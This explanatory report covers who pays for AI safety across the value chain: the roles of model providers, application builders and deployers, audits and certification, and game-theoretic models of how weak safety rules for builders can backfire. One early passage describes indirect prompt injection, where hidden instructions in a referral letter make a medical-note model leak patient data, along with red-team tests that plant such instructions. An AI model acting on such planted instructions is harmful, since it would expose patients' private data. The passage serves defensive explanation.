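# Security of AI products across the value chain: third-party audits and who bears the cost of safety

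## How an AI product is built and what a security audit checks

Most AI products are the work of at least two firms. A model provider trains a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, and sells access to it. An application builder adapts the model into a product for a particular job. A deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, uses the product in its own work. The value chain is the sequence of firms from the model's training to its final use. Each firm can spend money to make the product safer, but each has some reason to hope that another firm will do so instead.

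*Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article by the researcher Benjamin Laufer in Fast Company Middle East, gives the example of a company that builds software for summarising doctors' notes. The company buys access to a language model rather than training one, and adapts it to the clinic. Products of this kind are already in use, and NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes how they work. A microphone records the consultation, software transcribes the speech, and a language model condenses the transcript into a note, often following a template. The doctor checks and approves the note before it goes into the patient's record.

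The note can be wrong by accident. NHS England warns that it may have gaps, that the product may struggle with some accents and rapid speech, and that a patient's hypothetical remark may be recorded as a confirmed diagnosis. Someone can also attack the product through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model will process, such as a referral letter. The model then acts on them as if they came from the user. NHS England mentions this as a way to extract personal data.

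Writers on AI define safety and security differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses "safety" for preventing unintentional harm and "security" for protection against deliberate attack. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts misuse under safety. A wide definition of safety is the most useful for a question about costs, because a patient with a false diagnosis on file is equally badly off whether a bug or a hacker put it there. Safety here means a low risk of harm from any cause, and security, meaning resistance to deliberate attack or misuse, is one part of it.

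### Who controls what

The provider makes the decisions that every product on its model inherits:

- It chooses the training data and methods, and tests the model's general behaviour.
- It builds the model's safeguards. These include training the model to refuse certain requests, and filters that screen what goes into the model and what comes out.
- It guards the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the provider's other controls.
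- It writes the documentation, which is often most of what a builder knows about the model.

The builder decides what the model can reach and do inside the product:

- It decides which data the software can read: today's transcript only, or the patient's whole history.
- It connects other tools, such as a calendar or a referral system, and sets the permissions on them. If an attacker hijacks software that can only draft text, a doctor may still catch the result. Software that can send referrals by itself leaves less room for that.
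- It tests the product on clinical material, and may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples from the clinic.
- It monitors errors once the product is in use.

Microsoft divides the security work along similar lines, into platform, application and usage layers. The hospital is mostly responsible for the usage layer, which covers who can log in, how the hospital protects its devices and what staff learn about the tool. NHS England also divides the safety documentation. It expects the supplier to complete one clinical safety case under the DCB0129 standard and the hospital to complete another under DCB0160. It also wants the hospital to collect and analyse its own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

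No single firm has full knowledge of the product. Laufer points out in Fast Company Middle East that the provider cannot anticipate every clinical use, and the builder cannot easily find weaknesses that came with the model. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), therefore recommends that providers tell deployers about intended uses and that deployers report back on the changes they made and what happened in practice. The agency adds that fine-tuning a model may reduce its dangers or make them worse, so a provider's test results may no longer hold for the model inside the product.

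Updates cause a similar problem. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a firm updates its speech-to-text model. The new version is better overall but worse at a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The errors end up in medical notes that feed a second firm's product, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predictions get worse, doctors respond more slowly to high-risk patients, and several hospitals drop the product. The maker of the sepsis product may not know that the speech-to-text firm exists.

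Real chains often involve more than two firms and a hospital. Hopkins and colleagues count six roles, including data suppliers, cloud companies and intermediaries that sell services such as fine-tuning, and one company can fill several of them. The two-firm example omits this detail but keeps the feature that matters most for costs, which is that different firms can prevent different failures.

### Audits, evaluations, red-team tests and certificates

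An audit compares a firm or product with requirements written down beforehand. This is roughly the definition in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standards bodies' vocabulary for checks of every kind. For the notes software, one requirement might be that only a patient's own care team can open that patient's transcripts. The auditor would read the access settings, check the logs, interview staff, perhaps try to open a transcript from the wrong account, and then report how far the product meets the requirement.

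ISO/IEC classifies checks by who does them. A builder that inspects its own software carries out a first-party check, even if it hires a consultant who works under its control. A hospital that inspects its supplier carries out a second-party check, since it has an interest as a user. NHS England and the British medicines regulator ask for contracts that give hospitals the right to audit compliance, including when the underlying model changes (NHS England, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, 2026). A third-party audit needs an organisation that is free from the supplier's control and has no interest in the product as a user. The definition does not mention who pays, so a firm can pay for its own third-party audit, which raises an old worry that the firm may influence the result.

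For the most capable models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to verify the developer's own claims, using secure access to non-public information, in addition to making a comparison with standards. An audit then deserves more confidence when the auditor takes less on trust. An auditor who relies on company documents may catch honest mistakes, but ruling out deception takes far more access and time, and Brundage and colleagues expect the cost to rise accordingly.

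What an audit can establish also depends on which part of the chain the auditor examined. *Audit Cards* (2025) distinguishes model audits, governance audits and application audits. In the example, these would examine, respectively, the model itself, how the provider runs its safety work, and the notes software as doctors use it. An application audit can establish that the builder set permissions properly and still miss a weakness in the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues therefore hold that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the model has also been audited. An auditor who examines only the model, however, does not learn which hospital systems a builder will later connect to it.

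People often use three other words as if they meant "audit".

A model evaluation measures a property of a model. For example, a tester might run a thousand transcripts through the model and count the resulting notes that contain a drug nobody mentioned. *Audit Cards* treats the evaluation as a test that an auditor runs within a model audit. The evaluation produces a number, but someone still has to decide what number is good enough.

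A red-team test is an invited attack. The name comes from Cold War military exercises in which the red team played the enemy. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". For the notes software, testers might plant hidden instructions in a referral letter and see whether patient data leaks. CISA's *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency, reserves the term for third-party tests. NIST's definition does not require this, and companies use the term for their own exercises, so it is worth asking who ran the test. A test that finds nothing is fairly weak evidence that a product is secure, because it covers only the attacks the testers tried in the time they had. CSET describes red-teaming as one phase of a broader testing process.

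A certification is an auditor's published statement that a firm met a named standard, within a stated scope and period. *What is certification?* (2021), by IAF, a former international accreditation association, gives the example of ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for how an organisation manages information security. A builder could hold that certificate and still sell software that invents diagnoses, because the standard does not cover the accuracy of medical notes. A certificate also does not by itself entitle anyone to money. According to the ISO/IEC text that Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide "contractual or other legal guarantees".

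### Four costs under one name

"Who bears the cost of safety?" can be a question about any of four things, and the answers can differ.

- Prevention is the work that makes harm less likely or less severe: better training, tighter permissions, clinical testing, a doctor's time spent reading the note.
- The audit costs the auditor's fee, plus the staff time and access that the audited firm has to provide. An audit can find a weakness, but fixing it is prevention and costs extra.
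- Compensation is what one party pays another after harm. It moves a loss from the victim to someone else and does not undo it.
- Uncompensated harm stays with whoever suffered it. A patient gets the wrong treatment because of a faulty note, never learns why, and makes no claim.

Manufacturers have long kept accounts of this sort. The American Society for Quality's *Cost of Quality (COQ)* separates an organisation's spending on preventing defects, appraising its products and dealing with the consequences of failure. These correspond fairly well to the first three costs. The fourth has no counterpart, because harm that nobody claims for uses none of the firm's resources and so never enters its books.

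Keeping the costs separate makes clear that a builder can reduce its own costs without reducing the damage from a failure. If its contract says it owes the hospital very little after a failure, the hospital or the patient bears more of the loss. The party that pays compensation also need not be the one that could have prevented the harm. NHS England warns hospitals that a claim may fall on them if the supplier lacks sufficient insurance, because they cannot delegate their duty of care to patients.

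### Why a firm may spend too little

A safer model benefits the provider, the builder, the hospital and the patient, but the firm that makes it safer pays the full cost. Economists call this kind of good a public good, and they call it free riding when one party does less because another will make up the difference.

For example, suppose a serious failure would cost the provider $60,000 in lost business and the builder $80,000, and a month of testing costs $5,000 whichever firm runs it. The first month lowers the chance of failure by 10 percentage points, and the next four lower it by 7, 4, 3 and 2 points. If the provider were alone, it would pay for one month, which would save it $6,000 on average, but not a second, which would save it $4,200. The builder alone would pay for two months. But if the provider expects the builder to run two months of testing, it runs none itself, because a third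 month would save it only $2,400.

The product therefore gets two months of testing. A third month would save the two firms $5,600 in total, more than it costs, but the builder would save only $3,200, so it will not pay for the month alone. If a patient would also suffer $50,000 of uncompensated harm, a fourth month would be worth its cost too, but neither firm has a financial reason to count that harm.

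The example assumes that either firm's testing is as good as the other's. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian compares this case with two others, using a city's defences as an illustration. In the first, the strength of the wall depends on the builders' total effort, and those who care less leave the work to whoever has the most to gain relative to cost. In the second, the wall is only as good as its lowest point, so extra effort by one builder is wasted unless the others match it. In the third, there are several walls and only the highest counts, so one builder's effort is enough and the others can again free-ride.

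An AI product probably contains all three. A filter against hidden instructions might work equally well whether the provider or the builder runs it. But clinical testing by the builder does not protect the provider's weights from theft, and the provider cannot fix careless permissions in software it has never seen. How much a firm can free ride depends on which weaknesses another firm can fix for it, which is partly a technical question.

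Law and contracts then change what each firm stands to lose. A rule for one firm also changes what the others expect it to do, and in at least one economic model, a weak safety requirement for builders alone leaves the product less safe than no rule. The question is how providers, builders and deployers divide prevention and audits, who pays when prevention fails, and how that division affects the safety of the final product.

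Five kinds of evidence are relevant to this question, and none is sufficient alone. Economic models can show how firms would respond to each other under stated assumptions, but not how large the effect is in any real market. Experiments on AI systems can test whether a builder can remove a weakness that the provider left, but not whether the builder would choose to pay for it. Field studies of auditors involve real money and real reports, but they come mainly from other industries, and it is uncertain whether their findings apply to AI. Evidence about present practice depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. Laws and contracts set out who owes what to whom, which may differ from who ends up paying.

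## A model in which rules for application builders lower safety

A regulator who wants safer software for medical notes must decide which firm to regulate. There is a reasonable case for choosing the builder, which knows the clinic and is the last firm to change the product before a doctor uses it. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulation target use cases and their impact rather than the technical specification of AI systems, but also that it cover the entire chain of risk behind a use.

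*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026), published in the US journal PNAS, models mathematically what happens when different rules apply to the two firms. Its main result is that a weak rule for the builder can leave the product less safe than no rule at all, because the provider cuts its own safety work and leaves the builder to make up the difference. An earlier draft with the same title (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this result arises in a simpler version that readers can check by hand, in which safety is the only thing the firms choose.

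### The order of play

The game has two players, a provider and a builder, and runs in four steps.

1. The regulator announces a safety floor for the provider (θ_G), for the builder (θ_D), or for both. A floor of zero means no rule.
2. The provider invests and brings the model to safety level β₀, which has to be at least θ_G.
3. The builder sees the model and brings the finished product to safety level β₁. This cannot be lower than β₀, and it has to be at least θ_D.
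4. The product goes on sale and earns rβ₁, so a safer product earns more. The provider receives a share δ of the revenue and the builder receives the rest.

Either firm can refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing. G and D stand for "generalist" and "domain specialist", the paper's names for the two firms.

The builder's floor applies to the finished product, so the provider's work counts towards it. Most of what follows depends on this detail.

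Each firm pays for the safety it adds, and its cost grows with the square of the amount, so each further improvement costs more than the one before. The profits are:

U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1−δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here c₀ and c₁ are numbers for how expensive safety is for the provider and the builder.

### Solving the game backwards

The provider's best choice depends on how the builder will respond, so it is easiest to start with the builder.

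Each unit of safety brings the builder (1−δ)r in revenue, but each costs more than the last. The builder stops after adding (1−δ)r/2c₁, when the cost of another unit equals the revenue it brings. This amount does not depend on β₀, so without a rule the builder adds the same amount of safety however much work the provider did.

A floor changes the builder's choice only if the builder would otherwise choose a level below it. The builder then meets the floor exactly, unless β₀ is lower than θ_D − √((1−δ)rθ_D/c₁), in which case it would make a loss and so refuse to take part.

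The provider can foresee all of this and chooses the more profitable of two plans. It can act as if the builder had no floor. Each unit of safety it adds then raises the finished product's safety by one unit, and its best choice is β₀ = δr/2c₀. Alternatively, it can leave safety far enough below the builder's floor that the builder has to make up the difference. The product then ends up at the floor however much the provider contributes, so extra safety work earns the provider nothing, and it does as little as its own floor allows and the builder will tolerate.

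### A worked example

Laufer and colleagues use a case in which c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1. Suppose the firms also split the revenue equally, so δ is 1/2. Without a rule, the provider brings the model to 0.25 and the builder adds another 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the builder's product to reach at least 0.49, a level both firms already exceed. With this rule, the provider can do nothing and still count on a product at 0.49, because the builder has to reach that level to sell anything. The provider's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. The builder does all the work and its profit falls to 0.0049, but it still takes part because it would otherwise earn nothing.

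The same formulas give the outcome under other rules:

| Rule | Safety of the model | Safety of the product | Provider spends | Builder spends | Provider's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Builder at least 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.2000 | 0.0400 |
| Builder at least 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.2401 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
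| Builder at least 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.0858 | 0.5000 | 0.4142 | 0 |
| Provider at least 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.2500 | 0.0625 | 0.1250 | 0.3125 |
| Provider at least 0.50, builder at least 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The provider earns half of the floor if it does nothing and 0.1875 if it carries on as before, so it earns more by doing nothing once the floor is above 0.375. A floor below 0.375 has no effect. A floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. The loss is largest at the bottom of that range, where the product loses almost a quarter of its safety, and is only 2 percent at 0.49.

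A floor can lower safety only if it is below 0.5, because a builder that complies with a floor of 0.5 or more cannot end up with a less safe product than before. "Weak" in the paper's title means a floor at or below the level that the firms would have reached anyway. A strict floor for the builder alone does raise safety in this model. With a floor of 1, the provider has to put some work back in, because the builder would otherwise make a loss and quit. The provider does just enough to prevent that and keeps all of the profit.

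A floor for the provider alone cannot lower safety either, because the builder still adds its usual 0.25. But it cannot raise safety as far as a floor for the builder alone can. The provider would make a loss and quit if the regulator tried to push the product's safety much above 0.93, whereas a builder-only floor can go as high as 2 before the firms quit.

In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer says the rule can backfire because the provider can cut its safety investment by more than the builder adds. This is true if investment is measured by the safety it produces, since under the 0.49 floor the provider removes 0.25 and the builder adds only 0.24. It is not true of the money spent, which rises from a combined 0.125 without the rule to 0.2401 with it. The firms pay almost twice as much for a slightly less safe product because the builder alone now has to make all the expensive last improvements.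 A regulator who looked only at total safety spending would therefore think the rule had worked.

Free riding in this model also differs from the kind in the earlier testing example because it depends on a rule, the safety floor. Without the floor, a provider that does less work gets a less safe product and less revenue, since the builder will not make up the difference.

### Why the result is more general than the example

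Laufer and colleagues prove that in every safety-only game of this kind, some minimum safety requirement for the builder lowers safety, as long as each firm gets a share of the revenue.

Suppose the regulator sets the floor a small amount ε below the safety level that the product reaches without a rule, and the provider then cuts its own contribution by 2ε. If the builder added only its usual amount, the product would be ε below the floor, so the builder has to add an extra ε. The product ends up ε below its old level, so the provider saves the cost of 2ε of safety but loses revenue on only ε. Before the rule, the provider had chosen the point where the saving from a small cut matched the lost revenue. Now the same cut loses it half as much revenue, so cutting raises its profit. In the example, ε is 0.01, and going from 0.25 to 0.23 saves the provider 0.0096 and loses it 0.005 in revenue.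 Cutting its contribution to zero raises its profit even more.

The PNAS version of the theorem contains a misprint. It gives the floor as β₀ᴬ − ε, just below the level of the provider's model, where A stands for "anarchy", Laufer and colleagues' word for the game without rules. The floor should be β₁ᴬ − ε, just below the level of the finished product, as in the first draft. In the example, β₀ᴬ is 0.25, and a floor just under 0.25 changes nothing, because the builder would exceed it even if the provider did no work. The proof sketch in PNAS involves finding a floor below β₁ᴬ, and in the appendix to a revised draft, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), the floor is also arbitrarily close to β₁ᴬ. The misprint does not affect the result, but anyone who applied the printed formula would look for backfiring at the wrong floor level.

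How much a floor can reduce safety depends on the provider's share of the revenue, δ. With equal costs and a provider share of up to one half, floors from 0.5 − δ/4 to 0.5 lower safety. If the provider gets half of the revenue, this is the range above, which starts at 0.375. If it gets a tenth, the range starts at 0.475, so the product can lose at most 5 percent of its safety. The share also matters because the firms might change it.

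### What happens if the firms renegotiate

The worked example keeps the revenue split at one half. The existence proof in the 2025 draft by Laufer and colleagues uses the same costs and the same floor of 0.49, but in it the two firms learn about the rule and then choose the split that maximizes their total profit. They give the provider 351/400 of the revenue, or about 88 percent, instead of the half they would choose without a rule.

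The provider then has a reason to keep working on safety. It brings the model to 0.245, and the builder adds another 0.245. The product ends at 0.49, as it does with a fixed split, so the rule still backfires. With a fixed split, the builder does all the safety work and keeps half of the revenue. After the renegotiation, it does half of the work and keeps an eighth of the revenue, which just covers its costs. The provider's profit is 0.36995. The firms divide the safety work equally, but they don't share the burden fairly.

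Negotiation may not produce the split that maximises total profit, and a builder might well refuse a deal that leaves it with nothing. Laufer and colleagues therefore simulate two other outcomes: the split that maximises the product of the two profits, known as the Nash solution after the economist John Nash, and the split that maximises the smaller profit. They solve 49,686 games with different floors and splits, this time including performance as well as safety. Some floors backfire under all three kinds of bargain. However, they describe the backfiring cases as a narrow set with modest effects on safety, and find that rules that help both firms cover a wider range.

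These simulations solve the same equations at different settings. They show how often rules backfire in the model, but the large number of simulated games is no evidence about real firms.

### Why both firms might want a rule

The last row of the table shows the paper's second result. Floors of 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the builder make the product twice as safe as it is without a rule, and raise each firm's profit from 0.1875 to 0.25. The higher profits seem odd, since the firms were free to choose these levels without a rule.

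Each firm pays the full cost of its own work but gets only half of the resulting revenue. Suppose the firms agree, without a regulator, to contribute 0.5 each. Once the provider has contributed its 0.5, the builder earns 0.25 if it keeps its promise, but 0.3125 if it contributes only 0.25. If the builder breaks its promise, the provider earns 0.125, less than it would have earned with no agreement. The provider expects this, so it never contributes the 0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms would be better off if both kept the agreement, but each does better by breaking it.

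A floor for both firms solves the problem because neither can back out. Economists call this a commitment device. Laufer and colleagues point out that the firms would be willing to pay for it, up to 0.0625 each in this example. They suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation. But a company could also call for regulation for its public image or in the hope of burdening its competitors, and the model can't be used to tell these motives apart.

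Under the general theorem, both firms gain if the regulator sets the provider's floor slightly above its unregulated level and the builder's floor above the product's unregulated level by twice that amount. Large increases can still hurt them. In the example, neither firm has a reason to take part if a floor is above 2.

Whether the firms need a regulator for this depends on what contracts they can write. In the model they can agree only on a fixed percentage of revenue. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that their result can be read as showing that such contracts are a poor choice here, and that a safety floor works like a more elaborate contract. If the two firms could write and enforce a contract for 0.5 and 1, they would reach the same safety without a regulator. A floor of 0.49 for the builder would then change nothing, because the firms would have no reason to choose that level. The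 same is true if one company owns both businesses. The floor can therefore backfire only when the firms are separate and cannot hold each other to a level of safety. That is plausible when safety is hard to measure, but then the regulator would also have difficulty measuring it.

### Adding performance

Real firms also spend money on making a product more capable, and the PNAS version includes this as a second choice. The provider picks a performance level α₀ along with β₀, the builder raises them to α₁ and β₁, and the revenue is r_α α₁ + r_β β₁. The provider's cost becomes:

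c_αα α₀² + 2c_αβ α₀β₀ + c_ββ β₀²

The builder's cost has the same form, applied to what the builder adds. The new part is the cost interaction, c_αβ. If it is negative, work on safety lowers the cost of performance, as cleaner training data might. If it is positive, work on safety raises the cost of performance, as when a filter against dangerous requests also blocks legitimate questions about drug doses and someone has to sort them out. If it is zero, work on one does not change the cost of the other.

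The theorem says that some builder floor backfires if, for each firm, c_αβ is smaller than all three of these quantities:

- √(c_αα c_ββ)
- c_αα r_β / r_α
- c_ββ r_α / r_β

The first part of the condition rules out cases where the costs of safety and performance are so interdependent that investing in both never makes sense. The other two parts ensure that each investment is still worth making alongside the other. Together, the three parts guarantee that, without a rule, both firms would invest in both safety and performance.

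For example, suppose that c_αα and c_ββ are both 1 and that customers pay half as much for a unit of safety as for a unit of performance. The three quantities are then 1, 0.5 and 2, so the theorem applies as long as the interaction is below 0.5. If safety interferes with performance more than that, the market may not pay for any safety, which would leave none for a floor to reduce.

The result about mutual benefit also requires that the interaction not be too strongly negative. In this example, it must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. If safety already makes performance much cheaper, the firms may have enough reason to invest in both, and forcing them to do slightly more may not raise their profits.

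Laufer and colleagues map the simplest case, with no interaction and an equal split, by solving the game for 105,651 pairs of floors. Floors for the builder alone still backfire from 0.375 to 0.5. But the provider can now avoid all safety work until the builder's floor reaches 0.75, compared with 0.5 in the safety-only game. The provider has more room to free ride because the builder earns extra money from performance and would rather spend it on safety than leave the market.

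The first draft also varies how safety and performance interact. When only the builder must meet a minimum safety level, the provider in those simulations spends only on performance, and the builder brings the product up to the required safety. As safety and performance interfere more, the builder stops working on performance, so it ends up doing all of the safety work while the provider does all of the performance work.

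### How far to trust the premises

The PNAS paper contains no data. Laufer and colleagues call their claims "model-based existence results, rather than direct policy prescriptions", and they say the model should not guide a choice between, for instance, taxes and product liability. They prove that rules for application builders can backfire under certain premises. How worried a regulator should be depends on how well those premises describe AI products, and some fit better than others.

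In the model, customers pay more for a safer product. Hospitals probably prefer safer software, but they can only pay for safety they can see, and harm that nobody traces to the software has no effect on sales. Suppose r is 0.2 in the worked example instead of 1. The unregulated product then reaches a safety level of only 0.1, and the floors that backfire lie between 0.075 and 0.1. A floor of 0.3 for the builder would triple the product's safety. The danger of backfiring is therefore greatest where the market already rewards safety fairly well, and it shrinks as that reward falls and the need for a rule grows. Because the harms of medical software are often hidden, I expect its market to reward safety poorly, but nobody has measured r.

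The model also measures safety on a single scale and treats a unit from the builder as equal to a unit from the provider. This matches Varian's total-effort case, but not his case of a wall that is only as good as its lowest point. If the product were only as safe as the weaker of the two firms' contributions, a builder could not reach a floor of 0.49 on top of an AI model with zero safety. The builder would leave the market and the provider would lose its revenue, so the provider could not free ride as the model describes. Which case is more accurate will differ from one weakness to another and is largely a question for experiments.

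The game also leaves out the damage that fine-tuning can do to a provider's safety work, especially in models with open weights, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

I think it matters more what the rule measures. The floor in the model is a level of safety that the finished product has to reach. Many rules instead require a firm to do specific work, such as a month of clinical testing, however safe the AI model was to begin with. Suppose the regulator requires the builder to add at least 0.3 of its own. If the provider cuts its contribution, the product gets worse by the full amount of the cut, as it would without a rule. The provider therefore stays at 0.25, and the product rises to 0.55. Such a requirement does not lower safety in the model at any strength the builder can afford, because the provider cannot pass its work to the builder. It may be wasteful, though, because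 the builder has to do the work even when the provider has already done it.

The model assumes perfect enforcement, so a product below the floor earns nothing. Patchy enforcement can make the backfiring worse, even though the provider can no longer rely on the builder to meet the floor. Suppose the provider expects the regulator to enforce the 0.49 floor half of the time, and the builder learns whether the floor will be enforced before it invests. The provider then does best to cut its contribution from 0.25 to 0.125. The product reaches 0.49 if the regulator enforces the floor and only 0.375 if not, so on average it is less safe than under perfect enforcement.

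The provider also needs to know the builder's costs. Under the 0.49 floor, the builder's profit is so small that the builder would quit if its costs were just over 2 percent higher than the provider expected. A careful provider would leave a margin and do some of the safety work. This would spare the builder some of the cost, but the product's safety would stay at 0.49 for any provider contribution up to 0.24.

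Finally, the proofs cover only two firms. A real provider sells the same model to many builders, which can spread the damage. Suppose it sells to two identical builders and the other numbers match the worked example. Without a rule, the provider raises the model's safety to 0.5 and both products reach 0.75. If one builder then faces a floor of 0.74, the provider does best by cutting the model's safety to 0.25. The regulated product drops to 0.74 and the unregulated one to 0.50. A weak rule for medical software could therefore do most of its harm to customers of, say, a legal assistant built on the same model. In the PNAS paper's illustration, the provider sells to builders in healthcare, law and finance, and a common floor for the builders makes all three products less safe.

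Laufer and colleagues say that healthy competition between providers could plausibly reduce backfiring. The builder under the 0.49 floor, for example, would switch to a rival whose model was already at 0.25. They leave competition among providers, builders and regulators to future work. At least one other theoretical model of the value chain finds no backfiring.

For evidence from outside its model, the PNAS paper draws on comparisons with other industries, including early internet services. In the 1990s, US courts held Prodigy liable for harmful posts because it moderated its users, but not CompuServe, which did no moderation. Congress then passed Section 230, partly out of concern that companies would stop moderating. The court rulings are a good example of a rule that discourages the behaviour it should encourage, but the mechanism differs from the one in the model. Prodigy was held liable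 because it moderated, whereas the provider in the model does less safety work because another firm must do it.

Amazon's delivery contractors are a closer match. Laufer and colleagues cite investigations of fatal crashes which found that Amazon pressured its contractors through strict financial and management policies but denied liability, saying the contractor was responsible. A powerful upstream firm thus left the duty of safety to weaker firms downstream. But the comparison does not show backfiring, because it does not establish that any rule made deliveries more dangerous.

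I think the model makes a good case for checking how a provider will respond before writing a rule for builders, but a weak case against any particular rule. In the model, a floor backfires when it is set slightly below what most careful firms already do. A cautious regulator may well choose such a floor, since few firms will object to it.

### Safety investment and third-party audits

Some press accounts described the result as more specific than it is. According to PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*, providers may free ride by cutting back on "measures such as third-party safety audits". Darth Sahara (2026) likewise reported in *Слабые правила безопасности ИИ делают продукты опаснее полного отсутствия правил*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, that rules that apply only to application builders make base-model developers give up their own checks and audits.

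The model does not include audits. It represents safety investment as a single quantity, and Laufer and colleagues give market research into unsafe uses, filters, and further training to prevent harmful output as examples. A provider's safety spending could include audits, and a provider that cut all of that spending would cut them too. But the model cannot show that providers would cut audits first, or at all.

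In the worked example, a strict safety floor for the builder alone makes the product just as safe as floors for both firms. This qualifies the claim that regulation has to be strict and has to target the companies that develop the models, as reported in the Gizmodo article *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026). The reason to include the provider is that the builder otherwise pays for most of the safety and keeps none of the profit.

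Audits differ from other safety spending because they produce information. If an audit showed hospitals which products were safer, they might pay more for safety, which would correspond to a higher r and lead both firms to invest more. A regulator could also use audits to check whether a product met its safety floor. In the model, the builder knows exactly how safe the provider's work is, but real builders do not. A builder that has to meet a safety floor might therefore ask for more audits of the provider's AI model, even while the provider would like to spend less on making it safe.

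## Models with competing builders, negotiated fees and liability

In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak safety floor for the builder backfires because the provider can stop working on safety and still collect its share of the revenue. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar value chain, but with several competing builders and a different way of paying the provider, and finds no such effect. Comparing the two models shows which assumptions the effect depends on.

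Tsoy gives the example of competing travel agencies that each put a chatbot on the same provider's model. A chatbot may give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge the agencies more for a safer model. The game runs in four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety work to do on the model.
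2. Each builder negotiates an access fee with the provider.
3. Each builder decides how much safety work to add.
4. The builders decide how much to sell, and compete for customers.

Safety work here means collecting data and training the model on it. The provider's data is less relevant to a builder, such as a travel agency, than the builder's own data, so n units of provider effort count as only n^ρ units, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If the builder adds k units, the product's total is k + n^ρ. The builder's accident costs are Ab/(k + n^ρ)^β, where b is the size of the accident costs that training can remove, A is how strongly a builder's profit depends on its costs, and β is how quickly training reduces errors. These costs fall as the total rises, and the first units reduce them most.

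Each unit of the builder's own work costs it λ. It keeps adding units until the next one would save less in accidents than it costs, which happens when the total reaches a target:

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The builder therefore adds whatever is missing, and nothing if the provider has already reached the target:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Suppose the target is 10 and ρ is 0.5, so that provider effort counts as its square root. If the provider's effort is 25, it counts as 5 and the builder adds 5. At 49, it counts as 7 and the builder adds 3. At 144, it counts as 12 and the builder adds nothing, so the total is 12. A law that requires a total of at least 8 changes nothing in these cases, because the total is at least 10 without it.

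### What the provider earns from safety

The negotiated fee stops the provider from leaving all the safety work to the builders, even though the builder's rule means they would do whatever it left undone. A builder with less safety work left to do gains more from using the model, and the provider gets part of that gain when they negotiate the fee.

Suppose, for example, that there are five builders. Each pays 1 per unit of safety work, and its accident costs are 100 divided by the total, which gives the target of 10. The provider pays 0.25 per unit of effort above a starting level of 1, and the fee is a flat sum that splits each builder's gain from the model equally. Raising the provider's effort from 16 to 25 costs 2.25 and saves each builder one unit of work, or 5 in all. The provider gets half of that saving, 2.50. Going from 25 to 36 would cost 2.75 and again bring in 2.50, so the provider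 stops at 25.

Stopping here is too early for the industry as a whole, because going to 100 would save the builders 25 and cost the provider another 18.75. But the provider's fees would rise by only 12.50. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem. Together, the builders would be willing to pay for the extra work, but each negotiates separately, after the provider has invested. If the provider charges by the token (roughly, by the amount of text the model processes), it does even less, because these fees also raise the builders' running costs and leave less to share.

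The builders, however, do more safety work than would maximise the industry's profit. A builder with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the builder but mostly a transfer within the industry. If the five builders' products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale, on which 1 means identical), industry profit is highest when their safety work totals about 6.5, but competition raises the total to 10.

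"Too much" here means more than is best for profit, not that the products are safer than they should be. If the benefit to customers of cheaper products also counts, the best total in the same example rises to about 10.3, slightly above what the builders choose. That figure leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix and finds that it can move the best level either way. More safety work prevents accidents, but it also makes the product cheaper to supply, so the builders sell more of it and cause more of the accidents that training cannot prevent.

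### Floors, audits, fines and subsidies

The table applies Tsoy's formulas to the five builders, assuming that the model saves each builder 20 before the costs of accidents and safety work. A builder's gain is how much better off it is after paying the fee than it would be without the model.

| Policy | Provider's effort | Each builder adds | Total | Provider's profit | Each builder's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
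| None | 25 | 5 | 10 | 6.50 | 2.50 |
| Product must reach 8 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 6.50 | 2.50 |
| Product must reach 12 | 25 | 7 | 12 | 5.67 | 2.33 |
| Provider must reach 49 | 49 | 3 | 10 | 5.50 | 3.50 |
| Provider must reach 100 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0.25 | 5.00 |
| Fines raise accident costs by 21% | 25 | 6 | 11 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Subsidy covers half of the provider's costs | 100 | 0 | 10 | 12.63 | 5.00 |
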